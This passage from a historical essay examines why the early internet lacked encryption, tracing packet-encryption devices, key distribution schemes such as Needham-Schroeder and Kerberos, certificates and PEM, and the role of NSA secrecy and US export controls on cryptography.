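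The delay probably had more to do with the customers than with the technology. An IPLI already looked up every destination in a table, so marking some entries as "do not encrypt" would have been a fairly small change. But the military had little use for a device that could be set not to encrypt, so nobody had paid for one.

### SP3

From 1986 to 1991, the NSA brought several companies together in the Secure Data Network System (SDNS) programme to agree on protocols that would let one company's equipment work with another's. SP3 was the protocol for individual packets.

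Bellovin describes the SP3 packet format in his slides on IPsec. The packet starts with an ordinary IP header, which routers can read. A short unencrypted header with a key identifier follows, then the protected data and a check value that reveals tampering. The receiver uses the identifier to find the key, the cipher and the addresses allowed to use them, so a member of the network who has a key cannot use it to pose as a host at another address. A flag shows which way the packet is travelling, so an attacker cannot send it back to its sender and have it accepted.

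The protected part could also include a complete IP header. A gateway at the edge of one site could then encrypt a whole packet and send it inside another packet to a gateway at another site. A wiretapper between them would see only the gateways' addresses.

SP3 users could choose secrecy, tamper detection or both. Bellovin suggests some would have wanted to skip the tamper check to save computing time on fast streams such as video, where an occasional wrong bit did no harm. SP3 also had no sequence numbers, so it could not detect packets that an attacker had recorded and resent.

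Paul Lambert, who took part in the 1996 discussion, recalled that much of the SDNS work was openly published from about 1988. Engineers outside the military could then study detailed specifications for encrypting IP packets, and the designers of IPsec used SP3 as a model. The existence of the earlier devices had not been secret. The May 1978 edition of Bolt Beranek and Newman's *Specifications for the Interconnection of a Host and an IMP*, a manual approved for public sale, had an appendix on connecting a host to a "secure PLI", but it did not give enough information to build one.

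### Encryption at the edge

Quinn DuPont and Bradley Fidler call this arrangement "edge cryptography" in their article on the PLI, *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017). A box at the edge of the network, separate from both the switches and the hosts, encrypted the data. As Keyed In summarises their argument, the military could use the civilian network without imposing its security rules on everyone else. Data was unencrypted between the host and the box, so guards and locked doors had to protect that stretch. A central authority distributed the keys and decided what to encrypt, which suited an army but not a network of independent institutions.

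In a later article, *Cybersecurity governance*, Fidler (2017) argues that the Defense Department kept network research separate from network security research and restricted the security technology to military networks. He concludes that its absence from the early internet was "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise". The PLI and BCR are strong evidence that it was not an oversight. It is more doubtful that the compromise was necessary, because BCR used a public cipher and ARPA had paid for its development, so a civilian version was at least technically possible by 1981.

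Kent's view that external hardware put off commercial users also needs some qualification, since several companies later sold such devices. Herbison, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), described a system for Ethernet in which boxes encrypted the data with DES and a VAX computer ran the key distribution centre. This was essentially BCR for an office network. Participants in the 1996 discussion recalled that DEC was selling the boxes in the late 1980s, that Xerox and Wang had rival products by about 1990, and that Semaphore followed in 1992. They gave no sales figures, so the market may have been small. Like the military, a company that bought such a system had a single management that could run the key distribution centre and tell everyone to use it.

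The internet of 1995 had no such management, but the ARPANET had come fairly close. Bolt Beranek and Newman reported in 1974 that, at ARPA's request, it was preparing to check the names and passwords of people who dialled in and to send each host a monthly statement of its traffic. The switches would also enforce rules about which groups of hosts could communicate. ARPA later had the authority to make every host change to TCP/IP, so it could plausibly have run a key distribution centre too. The hardware would have been a bigger problem, because somebody would have had to buy an encryption device for every host or write encryption software that the military itself would not have trusted.

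## Giving every computer a key and a verifiable identity

An encryption device on every host would have been useless until the hosts had keys, and accepting a key from an unknown party does not establish who that party is.

The simplest arrangement is a separate key for each pair of hosts, which takes n(n − 1)/2 keys for n hosts. *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) gives 213 hosts for August 1981, which would have needed 22,578 keys. That host count comes from the network's official register and predates the switch to TCP/IP. By August 1983 the register had 562 hosts, which would have needed 157,641 keys. A million hosts would need about 500 billion keys.

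A host's 561 DES keys would have filled about 4.5 kilobytes in 1983, so storing them would have been easy. The difficulty was delivering each key secretly to both hosts that shared it. Between August 1981 and August 1983, the number of pairs of hosts grew by about 185 a day. Most pairs never exchanged a packet, but nobody could predict which ones would. Diffie and Hellman (1976) noted in *New Directions in Cryptography* that businesses often deal with strangers and cannot delay a first conversation until a courier has brought the key.

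### A key server, step by step

A key distribution centre reduces the number of deliveries to one per host. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, published the best-known method. Each host shares one long-term key with the server. Suppose a host in Boston wants to talk to a host in Los Angeles:

1. Boston sends the server both hosts' names and a number that it has never used before. This message is unencrypted.
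2. The server makes up a session key. It replies with Boston's number, the name of Los Angeles, the session key and a sealed note, all encrypted with Boston's long-term key. The note contains the session key and Boston's name, encrypted with the long-term key of Los Angeles.
3. Boston decrypts the reply and forwards the note, which it cannot read or alter, to Los Angeles.
4. Los Angeles opens the note and sends Boston a number of its own, encrypted with the session key.
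5. Boston subtracts one from that number and sends back the result, encrypted with the same key.

If the reply left out Los Angeles's name, an intruder could change the name in the first message, and Boston would get a key for talking to the intruder's machine. Boston's number proves that the reply is not a recording of an old one. The last two steps are meant to assure Los Angeles that Boston is really there, but *Authentication Revisited* acknowledges that an attacker who had stolen an old session key could still get past them.

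The server's workload would have been manageable. If each of the 562 hosts of 1983 had started 100 sessions an hour, the server would have received about 16 requests a second. Each reply takes about seven DES blocks if each name, number and key fits into one block. Matt Bishop's fast DES code encrypts seven blocks in 16 milliseconds on a VAX-11/780, so one VAX could have served the whole network with about a quarter of its processing time. Hosts could also have kept the session keys they shared with regular partners instead of requesting new ones from the server.

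People close to the internet's design knew about this work. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Paving the Way for Today's Internet Encryption Standards* (2017), Michael Schroeder had belonged to the MIT security group that Stephen Kent joined. Needham and Schroeder thanked Kent for comments in their 1978 paper. The military's experimental BCR devices also got their keys from such a server. But Needham and Schroeder wrote for users who chose to communicate securely, and said they had not considered the extra problems of forcing everyone to do so.

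### Kerberos at MIT

MIT put a version of the method into daily use on its campus. *Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes how a user logs in. The user types a name, and the workstation asks the Kerberos server for a ticket. The server encrypts its reply with a key derived from the user's password. The workstation then asks for the password, decrypts the reply without sending the password over the network, and erases the password from memory.

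With this first ticket, the workstation can get tickets for particular services, such as the mail server. Each ticket contains the user's name, the workstation's address, an expiry time and a session key, all encrypted with a key shared only by Kerberos and the service. The workstation sends the ticket to the service, along with the current time encrypted with the session key. Someone who copies a ticket from the network can't use it because they don't have the session key. All the computers' clocks must agree to within a few minutes.

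From January 1987, all 5,000 users of MIT's Project Athena logged in with Kerberos, on a system with 650 workstations and 65 servers. A separate key for each pair of user and server would have required 325,000 keys, but Kerberos needed only about 5,000. Users hardly noticed it, and an administrator could replace a forgotten password. This is evidence against Vint Cerf's worry about students losing their keys, at least on a campus with staff to help them.

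Kerberos was mainly a way to prove identity, and programmers decided whether their programs also encrypted the data that followed. In a reader's comment on *Transport-level encryption with Tcpcrypt*, smoogen (2010) recalled that most people turned encryption off in the late 1980s because it took so much processor time during remote terminal sessions. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with how slowly DES ran in software.

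A central server is also a single point of failure, so MIT copied the user database to other machines every hour. If the main machine went down, people could still log in, and only new accounts and password changes had to wait.

Running copies of the Kerberos server did not limit its power. It stored every user's key and generated every session key, so whoever controlled it could log in as anyone, or record an encrypted conversation and read it. MIT's users could accept this because they already depended on MIT's staff to run their computers. An army can too, because the people who run the server are in the same chain of command as its users.

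### Rival organisations

In Needham and Schroeder's scheme, each organisation could run its own server, so the whole world did not have to share one. If Boston and Los Angeles used different servers, Boston's server would send the session key to Los Angeles's server, which would prepare the sealed note and return it. This took two extra messages. A badly run server could harm only its own users and those who dealt with them.

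The servers still needed keys to talk to each other. Needham and Schroeder suggested a master server that held all of these keys, but its operator could pose as any organisation's server. Kerberos had no master, so the administrators of each pair of organisations had to agree on a key. The number of keys therefore followed the earlier formula for pairs, with organisations in place of hosts. Lottor counted 900 internet domains in July 1988 and 17,000 in January 1992. If each had run a server, covering every pair would have required about 400,000 keys in 1988 and 144 million in 1992.

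Organisations could instead have vouched for one another in a chain. Steiner and colleagues pointed out that a service would then have only A's word that B said that C had identified the user, and would have to trust all three. Kohl, Neuman and Ts'o later explained in *The Evolution of the Kerberos Authentication Service* that Kerberos needed extensions to work in places unlike MIT.

ARPA might have run a master server in 1983, but by January 1992 the US government and military domains contained only 10 per cent of the hosts in Lottor's count. Australia and Germany had more than 31,000 hosts each, and commercial domains had 181,000. A German university or an American computer company would probably not have let a Pentagon contractor hold the means to read its traffic.

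Cryptographers had thought of a way to divide this power. Needham and Schroeder cite an earlier paper by Diffie and Hellman, which describes a scheme where every user registers with several servers so that one corrupt server cannot compromise anyone's security. Rival states could each have run one of the servers. But Diffie and Hellman called the scheme inconvenient and less secure than they wanted, and every new session would have depended on several servers.

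### Public keys and impostors

Public-key cryptography removes the need for a server that holds everyone's secrets. In Diffie and Hellman's method, all hosts agree on a prime number q and a base a. Each host picks a secret number x and publishes y = a^x mod q. Boston raises Los Angeles's published number to the power of its own secret number, mod q. Los Angeles does the same with Boston's published number and gets the same key.

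With the toy values q = 11 and a = 2, suppose Boston picks 3 and publishes 8, while Los Angeles picks 4 and publishes 5. Boston calculates 5^3 mod 11, Los Angeles calculates 8^4 mod 11, and both get 4. A wiretapper who sees only the 8 and the 5 has to work backwards to one of the secrets. For 200-bit numbers, Diffie and Hellman estimated that each host needed at most 400 multiplications per calculation, and that a wiretapper using the best method then known needed about 10^30 operations.

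But an intruder who controls a router can replace both published numbers with their own. Boston and Los Angeles then each share a key with the intruder, who decrypts each packet, reads it, encrypts it again and passes it on without either host noticing. Diffie and Hellman therefore wanted a public file of names and keys that anyone could read but that its keeper had to guard against changes. A user would have to appear in person only once, to register.

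In an MIT bachelor's thesis, *Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem*, Kohnfelder (1978) pointed out that a shared file of public keys would become large, busy and expensive to protect if everyone consulted it before every conversation. Kohnfelder's solution was the certificate, an entry that the keeper of the file signs and gives to the key's owner. The owner can send it to anyone over an insecure line, and the recipient checks the signature with the keeper's public key. The keeper never learns the owner's private key.

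Certificates greatly reduce the power of the central authority. The operator of a key distribution centre can read recorded traffic without anyone knowing. A dishonest certificate issuer has to sign a false certificate and then intercept the conversation as it happens, and the victim may keep the false certificate as evidence. Rival organisations could therefore accept a certificate issuer much more easily than a key distribution centre.

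Cancelling a certificate is harder than issuing one. If someone steals a private key, the matching certificate still looks valid. Kohnfelder compared this to a lost credit card and suggested circulating lists of bad certificates, giving certificates expiry dates, or checking suspicious ones with the issuer. Each remedy brings back some of the contact with a central office that certificates were supposed to avoid.

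### Keys in the ARPANET's host table

In 1983, the ARPANET already had something close to a public file. Lottor writes that nearly all hosts were registered with the Network Information Center at SRI, a research institute in California, which kept the official table of names and addresses. Adding a 664-bit public key for each of the 562 hosts would have made the table about 47 kilobytes larger, and a 50 kbit/s line could have carried the added data in eight seconds. SRI could have signed the table, and sites could have received SRI's public key with their new TCP/IP software.

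The calculations would have been slow but bearable. With Diffie and Hellman's method, two hosts can calculate their shared key once and store it. If each key took 30 seconds, as long as an RSA decryption, a VAX would have needed less than five hours to calculate keys for all 561 other hosts. Even if each key took four times as long, the host could have spread the roughly 19 hours of work over months.

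This scheme is hypothetical. Smaller computers would have taken much longer to run it. Anyone who stole a host's secret number could have read all the traffic that host had ever exchanged. The scheme would also have identified hosts but not the people using them. Still, it suggests that verified keys for hosts were feasible in 1983 without a server that could read everyone's traffic.

The opportunity did not last long. From about 1984 the Domain Name System, which divides the management of names among many organisations, gradually replaced the host table. The network also grew too large for a single office to register every computer. It gained 327 hosts, or about five a week, in the fifteen months to August 1983, and at least 414,000, or about 900 a day, in the fifteen months to January 1992.

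### One hierarchy for the world's e-mail

International standards bodies published X.509, a format for certificates, in 1988. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, traces it to the International Telecommunication Union, the treaty organisation through which national telephone monopolies coordinated their networks. X.509 was part of X.500, a plan for a worldwide directory in which a person's full name would list a country, then an organisation, then the individual. National authorities would control the directory and the certificates.

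The internet's engineers adopted X.509 for Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM), a system for encrypting and signing e-mail. *Privacy enhancement for Internet electronic mail* (Linn and Kent, 1989) set out the first plan for its certificates. According to Mueller, the plan made RSA Data Security, the company that controlled the RSA patent, a co-issuer of organisations' certificates in the United States, for a fee of $25 every two years. The US government had free use of RSA and could issue its own certificates. The plan assumed that other countries would set up their own authorities, but did not explain how these would work together.

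A second plan replaced this with one worldwide hierarchy. In *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail*, Kent (1993) put a single root authority at the top, and the newly founded Internet Society was to run it. The root would certify a small number of policy authorities, each with published rules on how carefully to check identities. These authorities would certify universities and companies, which would certify their own members, much as they already issued identity cards.

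To send an encrypted message, the sender's software first had to get the recipient's certificate. It checked the signature on that certificate from, say, the recipient's university, then the policy authority's signature on the university's certificate, then the root's signature on the policy authority's. It also checked that nobody had cancelled any of these certificates. After these checks, it encrypted the message with a new DES key and encrypted that key with the recipient's RSA public key.

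Two strangers could use the system only if every link between them and the root existed. Kent conceded in his plan that X.500 directories, where senders were supposed to look up certificates, would not be widespread soon. As a stopgap, people could include their certificates in their messages, but that did not help someone who wanted to encrypt a first message to a stranger.

Mueller reports that the single root for e-mail never came into operation, and the internet's standards body now lists Kent's plan as "historic". In a later proposal for secure e-mail, Hallam-Baker wrote that PEM failed because it did not work with MIME, the format for attachments and non-English text, which users cared about more, and because it depended on a trust model that proved unfeasible. A user on the PEM developers' mailing list complained in January 1995 that the certificate structure was too complicated, but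 suspected that people had rejected one particular program rather than PEM itself.

With so many faults at once, PEM was a poor test of a worldwide hierarchy. Its successor, S/MIME, makes a useful comparison because it worked with MIME and did not require a single root. Hallam-Baker notes that it became a standard feature of dedicated mail programs. Yet Bellovin observed in *Protecting the Internet Against Large-Scale Passive Monitoring* (2014) that most people still had no certificate and did not know what one was. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What ever happened to end-to-end email encryption?* had helped set up the certificate system for websites, but never found a way to extend it from an organisation's employees to people in general. Even with the format fixed and the single root gone, somebody still had to check each person's identity and issue a certificate, and most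 people saw no reason to ask for one.

### Encryption without identity

Perhaps the internet did not need to give every computer a verifiable identity. Two hosts can run Diffie and Hellman's key exchange without certificates, and a wiretapper who only listens learns nothing useful. Neither host knows who is at the other end, but that was also true on the unencrypted internet.

Bellovin argues that this is enough to stop mass surveillance. To pose as both ends of every conversation, an attacker would need a machine on every route that could handle all the traffic without noticeably slowing it. In the 1980s the attacker would also have had to do two slow key calculations for each pair of hosts, then decrypt and re-encrypt every packet. Certificates are necessary only where somebody might impersonate the other side, as in online banking.

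The remote-login program SSH, which appeared in 1995, uses a method called trust on first use. SSH stores a host's public key when a user first connects and warns the user if the host later presents a different one. To avoid triggering the warning, an intruder has to intercept the first connection and every later one. The warning is the weak point, because a new key may mean an attack or just a reinstalled computer, and users often cannot tell which.

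Tcpcrypt, which researchers proposed in 2010, builds similar encryption into TCP. When two hosts open a connection, each indicates that it supports tcpcrypt, and they agree on a key without involving the user. If either host does not support it, the connection continues unencrypted. This lets old and new hosts communicate, but an intruder who can alter packets can delete the offer of encryption and force both sides back to plain TCP.

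Bellovin sketched a similar scheme but found that the space for optional fields in TCP's header would hold a number of only about 128 bits, which might be too short to be secure. Bellovin therefore suggested using the first few hundred bytes of each connection's data instead. The designers of the 1970s could have avoided this problem by making the header larger.

The mathematics was available from November 1976, before TCP's design was final. In 1983, large hosts could have set up lasting keys with their regular partners, but not a fresh key for every connection. By 1990, computers were faster and the network was too big for a central office to check every host. Trust on first use suits that situation best. Encrypted remote logins were probably technically possible by then, since SSH came only five years later.

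Cryptographers had considered exchanging keys without checking identity, and rejected it. Kohnfelder wrote in 1978 that two parties could simply send each other their keys if they knew the line connected them reliably, but that this was insecure if an enemy could transmit messages. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder could alter anything on any line, and called this the only safe assumption. It is the right assumption for designing a bank's network or a military one, but for a network that otherwise had no encryption, it ruled out a partial protection that would have kept anyone who only listened from reading messages.

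Protection against eavesdropping would not have stopped other attacks. An unknown host could still have lied about its name, and an intruder on a local network could have altered packets as easily as read them.

### Identity against anonymity

Verified identities for people would have reduced privacy in ways that keys for hosts did not. In Needham and Schroeder's protocol, the first message to the server includes the names of both parties, so the server's operator could compile a record of everyone's contacts. Certificates avoid this, but a PEM certificate in its usual form revealed its owner's name and employer to anyone who received it.

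PEM's developers did not want full identification everywhere. In March 1994 a contributor to their mailing list summed up the members' wishes as anonymity in some situations, an e-mail address for casual use, and a full name and organisation mainly for commerce. Kent's 1993 plan allowed for anonymity through special authorities that would certify users who did not wish to give their names. Such a certificate can still show that two messages came from the same person. Ellison (1998) went further in a draft of *SPKI Certificate Theory*, rejecting as "wrong" the idea that certificates had to bind people to keys through trusted authorities.

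Requiring every user to have a verified name would also have made access depend on whoever issued the names. Kent expected most people to register through an employer or university. Under the plan, the government offices that issued driving licences might eventually have registered everyone else. Anyone without such a sponsor, or whose government disliked the internet, could have had trouble getting online.

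Governments tried to use certificates for surveillance. Mueller describes a draft White House paper of May 1996 that linked the regulation of certificate issuers to "key escrow", under which the authorities could obtain copies of users' private keys. A British proposal would have required licensed issuers to check that users had deposited their keys. These plans met strong opposition, and by then commercial issuers were already selling certificates without a special law. If the internet had started with a compulsory national hierarchy, governments could have added a key escrow requirement much more easily.

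Certificates for hosts would have been far less intrusive, because they would have revealed little more than a host's address already did. They would also have made it harder for one computer to pose as another. But a valid key shows only which machine sent a packet, not whether the machine's owner controls it. The Morris worm, for example, spread from infected computers whose keys would have been valid.

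## Secrecy and export law

Even with fast ciphers and verified keys, anyone building a secure internet would have faced a US government that kept its own cryptography secret and restricted the export of everyone else's. Some of the engineers who wrote early internet software consider these policies the main reason it had so little encryption, though they are mostly thinking of export law in the 1980s and 1990s. The evidence for the 1970s, when researchers were designing TCP/IP, is a few recollections and one well-documented letter.

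### Cerf's secret project

In the mid-1970s, while designing TCP/IP at Stanford, Vint Cerf also worked with the NSA on a secure version of the internet that used classified cryptography. He mentioned this in an online discussion in April 2014, adding, "At the time I couldn't share that with my friends." Others turned the remark into a story about obstruction. *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* (Leyden, 2014) reported that the NSA had been a barrier to standard encryption since the internet began. When chicksdaddy posted the news on Slashdot under a similar headline, *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, readers objected that the NSA had developed the technology, so without the agency Cerf would have had nothing to share.

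The readers were right that Cerf was describing a duty of secrecy and did not say that anyone had stopped him from using a public cipher. An open standard could not have included a secret cipher, but from 1977 designers could have used DES, a public one, as BBN did in the military's experimental BCR devices. Secrecy helps explain why the earliest versions of TCP had no encryption, but not why the version that the ARPANET adopted in 1983 still had none.

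Secrecy also kept practical experience from spreading. Karl Auerbach's group at SDC built a complete encrypted network, with its own addresses, on top of another network. The group also worked a little with a British government laboratory, according to Auerbach's *The invention of what we now call NAT* (2025). The cipher sat in what Auerbach calls "a very opaque box" that the engineers were not allowed to touch. The customer used the system for about two decades, but Auerbach suspects it had little influence on the public protocols because the group could not publish.

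### The reported warning to DARPA

David Reed made a more serious accusation, that the NSA warned DARPA off. He made it on his blog in 2002, in a reply to the White House security adviser Richard Clarke. The excerpt that Boing Boing reprinted includes the words "I am told", but Reed did not say who had told him, or who at the NSA had spoken to whom.

Reed wrote that the warning came at about the time Ron Rivest and his colleagues received a threatening letter from a senior military official about their work on RSA. That suggests a date of 1977. But the known letter from 1977 went to a professional society, and its author was an NSA employee who did not claim to be writing for the agency. Unless there was a second letter, Reed had some of the details wrong.

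Reed's other statements are less guarded. In a 2001 message that Atkinson quoted and disputed, he stated the "NSA-forced lack of end-to-end encryption" as fact. In 2009 he said that he had tried to get Stephen Kent's work into the original TCP standard "despite NSA opposition". Simpson (2009), in *TCP improved closing strategies?*, replied that he had started writing TCP/IP software in about 1979 and remembered no cryptography in the documents he was given. This is weak evidence against Reed, because a proposal that failed in 1976 or 1977 would not have appeared in documents from 1979. The acknowledgements in Kent's 1976 thesis at least confirm that Reed knew about the work at the time.

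The NSA's other activities do not show whether it gave a warning. Susan Landau notes in *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) that the agency has always had two functions, intercepting foreign communications and protecting American ones. It approved BBN's first packet encryption device for military use in 1975, and DARPA went on paying for encryption on TCP/IP networks until at least 1981. If the NSA did object, it did not stop DARPA from developing packet encryption. It could plausibly still have objected to putting encryption into a published protocol that foreign governments could copy, but the evidence for this is one designer's account of what other people told him.

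### The Meyer letter

The letter is much better documented. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published many of the new papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing and exporting such articles might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules on exporting weapons. He named no authors, but the IEEE issues he listed contained articles by Martin Hellman. Reporters soon discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

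According to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), Hellman was due to attend a conference at Cornell that October with two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. He asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. Schwartz thought that publication was legal. But under a broad reading of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, a public talk might count as an export, and nobody knew whether such a prosecution would survive a free-speech challenge. As Hellman remembers it, Schwartz said that Stanford would defend them but could not go to jail for them. Hellman presented the students' papers himself while they stood beside him on the stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

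The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated, and its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, without prompting from any NSA official, and that the government had not harassed researchers. The committee also found that vague regulations had created uncertainty that was bad for research. It published only a few pages of a classified study, so outsiders could not check how it had reached these conclusions.

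The NSA wanted more control than it had. An internal history declassified in 2009 records that the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's method as classified, even though they had invented it without access to secrets. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but the proposal was "dead on arrival". He settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers sent their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency also reviewed grant applications, though not always carefully. It approved the one that paid for Rivest's work on RSA because the wording was too general for the reviewers to see where it might lead.

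By the end of the 1970s, anyone could read about DES, public keys and key distribution centres. The government had failed to keep these ideas secret, but export law gave it much more control over products that used them.

### How export control worked

American law restricted the export of encryption products but let Americans use encryption at home. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe two systems of export control. The Commerce Department handled goods with both civilian and military uses, such as vehicles and copying machines, and generally set broad rules by type of product and destination. The State Department handled munitions. It classed all cryptography as munitions, whatever its purpose, and took advice from the NSA.

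A company that wanted to export a munition needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the final customer. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would allow for buying a large computer system. Naming the customer was also difficult, because manufacturers often sold through dealers who did not know or would not say who the buyers were. The State Department could also refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy the same product from another country.

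In *Nobody cared about security* (2018), David Rosenthal, an engineer who had a small part in these events, writes that the export controls covered even "hooks", the places in a program where somebody could later attach encryption. A developer therefore could not get round the law by exporting a program with hooks and letting foreign customers add the encryption.

Diffie and Landau argue that these rules also reduced the use of encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could sell one version with encryption to Americans and another without it to everyone else, but the two had to work together, and foreign customers would notice that theirs was worse. Few American customers wanted encryption enough to pay for the extra version, so companies often left encryption out altogether.

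### X, Kerberos and Berkeley Unix

The X Window System shows how this affected one program. Bob Scheifler and Jim Gettys started it at MIT in 1984. X lets a program run on one computer while its windows appear on another, so everything the user types, including passwords, may travel across the network. Gettys shared an office with Steve Miller, one of the programmers of Kerberos, and he and Scheifler knew from the start that X had a security problem.

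X's developers asked MIT whether they could include Kerberos. By Gettys's account, MIT's lawyers advised that X would fall under export control if its source code contained strong cryptography, even just for authentication, or called encryption functions in a separate library. MIT was giving X away to anyone who wanted it, and needing a licence for each foreign recipient would have made that impossible. The developers instead left room in X's message format for other authentication methods. Somebody wrote a Kerberos addition, but nobody could redistribute it until the rules changed, and by then people were using SSH to protect X.

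corbet (2018), in *Gettys*, a notice on the Linux news site LWN, quotes his conclusion that export controls "crippled Internet security and the design of Internet protocols from the very beginning". Gettys had given a shorter version of the story sixteen years earlier. Gettys (2002), in *X-windows security in Gnome*, wrote that the government had made it "impossible to deal with crypto" when X was designed. The two accounts agree, which makes it more likely that he remembers the episode correctly. It is good evidence for the mid-1980s, but X came years after the design of TCP/IP, so it cannot support the words "from the very beginning".

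MIT exported part of Kerberos by releasing Bones, a version with the encryption functions and every call to them removed. Programmers outside the United States put them back, and a Swedish group developed the result into a working Kerberos. Export law delayed the spread of Kerberos and forced people to do the same work twice, but did not confine it to the United States.

Berkeley Unix was more important to the internet, because many universities got their TCP/IP software with it. Rosenthal recalls that in the mid-1980s the developers of Berkeley Unix and other versions removed encryption, and the hooks for it, from the copies they sent abroad. Foreign users lost the little protection they had had. If Berkeley's TCP had encrypted its traffic, the university would have had to get an export license for every foreign copy or send out a second version without encryption. With a second version,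 connections between American and foreign hosts would have had to fall back to plain text.

### Encryption and authentication

Steven Bellovin's recollection seems to contradict Gettys's. In his slides on the history of IPsec, Bellovin says that exporting confidentiality technology required a licence, but that authentication technology "was not restricted". MIT's lawyers had told Gettys that even authentication would cause trouble.

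The two men's accounts differ partly because they describe different periods. Gettys asked for advice in the mid-1980s, when, according to Diffie and Landau, the munitions category covered all cryptography. By 1993 the arms regulations exempted products that only checked whether data had been altered or who a user was, provided they could not encrypt anything beyond what the check required. The designers of IPsec worked under this later rule.

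X with Kerberos inside would probably have needed an export licence even under the 1993 rules. Kerberos proves a user's identity by encrypting tickets with DES, so anyone with its source code has a complete DES routine that can encrypt any file or message. IPsec's authentication header instead calculates a check value from the packet and a secret key, and a receiver cannot use that calculation to hide data. Bellovin calls a packet with only this header "export-friendly".

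A secure internet design that only detected forged and altered packets might have escaped the export controls in the 1990s, but designers in 1976 or 1983 could not have counted on that. DES was the obvious tool for calculating check values at the time, and a program containing DES was legally a munition.

### The 40-bit versions

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security to ease the export of products that used two of the company's ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a DES key has 65,536 times as many. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month.

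They add that even such weak encryption could have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has to select the messages worth keeping within a fraction of a second, which is impossible if they take weeks to decrypt. Encrypting a few per cent of the world's traffic would have been enough to cause serious difficulty. A month's work was less of an obstacle for most eavesdroppers, who have a particular target.

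The deal came just before the web became popular. In mid-1994 Netscape finished its first design for SSL, which encrypts connections between browsers and websites, and it finished a second version by the end of the year. It then had to develop, test and distribute a strong version for Americans and a 40-bit version for export. Rosenthal recalls that this was too much trouble for many smaller companies and volunteer projects, which left encryption out. Sendmail, the program that carried much of the internet's e-mail, was one of them. The developers of OpenBSD, a free version of Unix, did all their cryptographic work in Canada, so the code entered the United States as an import.

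Developers also had reason to worry about prosecution. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. A federal grand jury began investigating him in 1993. A conviction could have brought three to five years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it. The government dropped the case in 1996 without explanation.

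Diffie and Landau give the dates on which the government relaxed the rules:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Easier approval for products with approved ciphers and keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1996 | Commerce Department takes over most exports of cryptography |
| 1997 | DES products allowed if the maker promises to develop a way to recover users' keys |
| September 1998 | Freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits |
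| January 2000 | Key length mostly ceases to matter; retail products need a single review |
| July 2000 | No licence needed for the European Union and nine other countries |

Pressure for the changes came from several sources. Bills in Congress would have taken the decision away from the president, European governments were abandoning their own controls, and volunteers in many countries were sharing source code, so there was no single manufacturer the government could order to withhold it. The US military also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but its makers would not include strong encryption until they could export it.

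### How much the law explains

Rosenthal argues that the law, more than indifference or technical difficulty, kept security out of the internet. He argues that this applies to the ARPANET too, because a network with cryptography would have had to stay inside the United States, and the ARPANET gained nodes in Norway and Britain in 1973.

His argument is weakest for those early years. Licences were a heavy burden for a company with thousands of unknown customers, but the ARPANET had one owner, the Defense Department, and in 1973 it had two foreign sites, both in allied countries. The department would have known who was receiving each device. Diffie and Landau note that the government was more likely to approve exports to allies. Ten years later, military planners intended to put government cipher machines on the Defense Data Network's overseas lines. Encrypting an ARPANET with foreign sites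 would have involved paperwork and some awkward negotiations about keys, but it need not have been illegal.

Export law also does not explain why the network lacked protections that needed no cryptography. Peter Kirstein, who ran the British connection from University College London, put a password on his gateway from the beginning so that the authorities in both countries could be sure who was using it. He believed it was the first password on the ARPANET, and reported no breach in fifteen years.

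The law became a much bigger obstacle once the internet began to spread through freely copied software. On the veterans' mailing list, Greg Skinner observed in 2026 that the government had been far more liberal with internet technology than with cryptography, and that tighter controls might have kept the internet from becoming what it is. Building encryption into TCP/IP would have brought the protocols under the stricter controls on cryptography. A designer who wanted universities around the world to adopt TCP/IP therefore had a good reason to keep encryption separate, whether or not the NSA had issued a warning.

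Foreign developers partly filled the gap. Steve Walker, a former NSA official who had founded a security company, testified to Congress that encryption was available outside the United States. But allied governments coordinated their export controls during the Cold War, and France also restricted encryption at home. Much of the internet's basic software was American, so foreign programmers were usually adding encryption to programs whose developers had been required to leave it out.

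Weak demand is the strongest rival explanation. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people took up encryption much more slowly than he had feared and that "there was no demand" for it outside governments. As a former head of the NSA, he had an interest in playing down the effect of its policies, but Dave, who was on the other side, had a similar experience. In *Radia's note*, he recalled working with Walker on a security system that worked as intended but that nobody wanted to sell.

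The two explanations overlap, because the export rules made encryption more expensive to offer, which discouraged companies most where few customers were asking for it. Events after 2000 suggest that demand mattered a great deal. By then an American company could ship one product with strong encryption to most of the world. Yet Bellovin found in 2001 that people rarely used cryptography, and in 2005 Diffie and Landau still called the protected share of the world's communications "minuscule". The old rules caused some of that delay, since most people were still running software designed to be exportable.

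## How a built-in cipher would have aged

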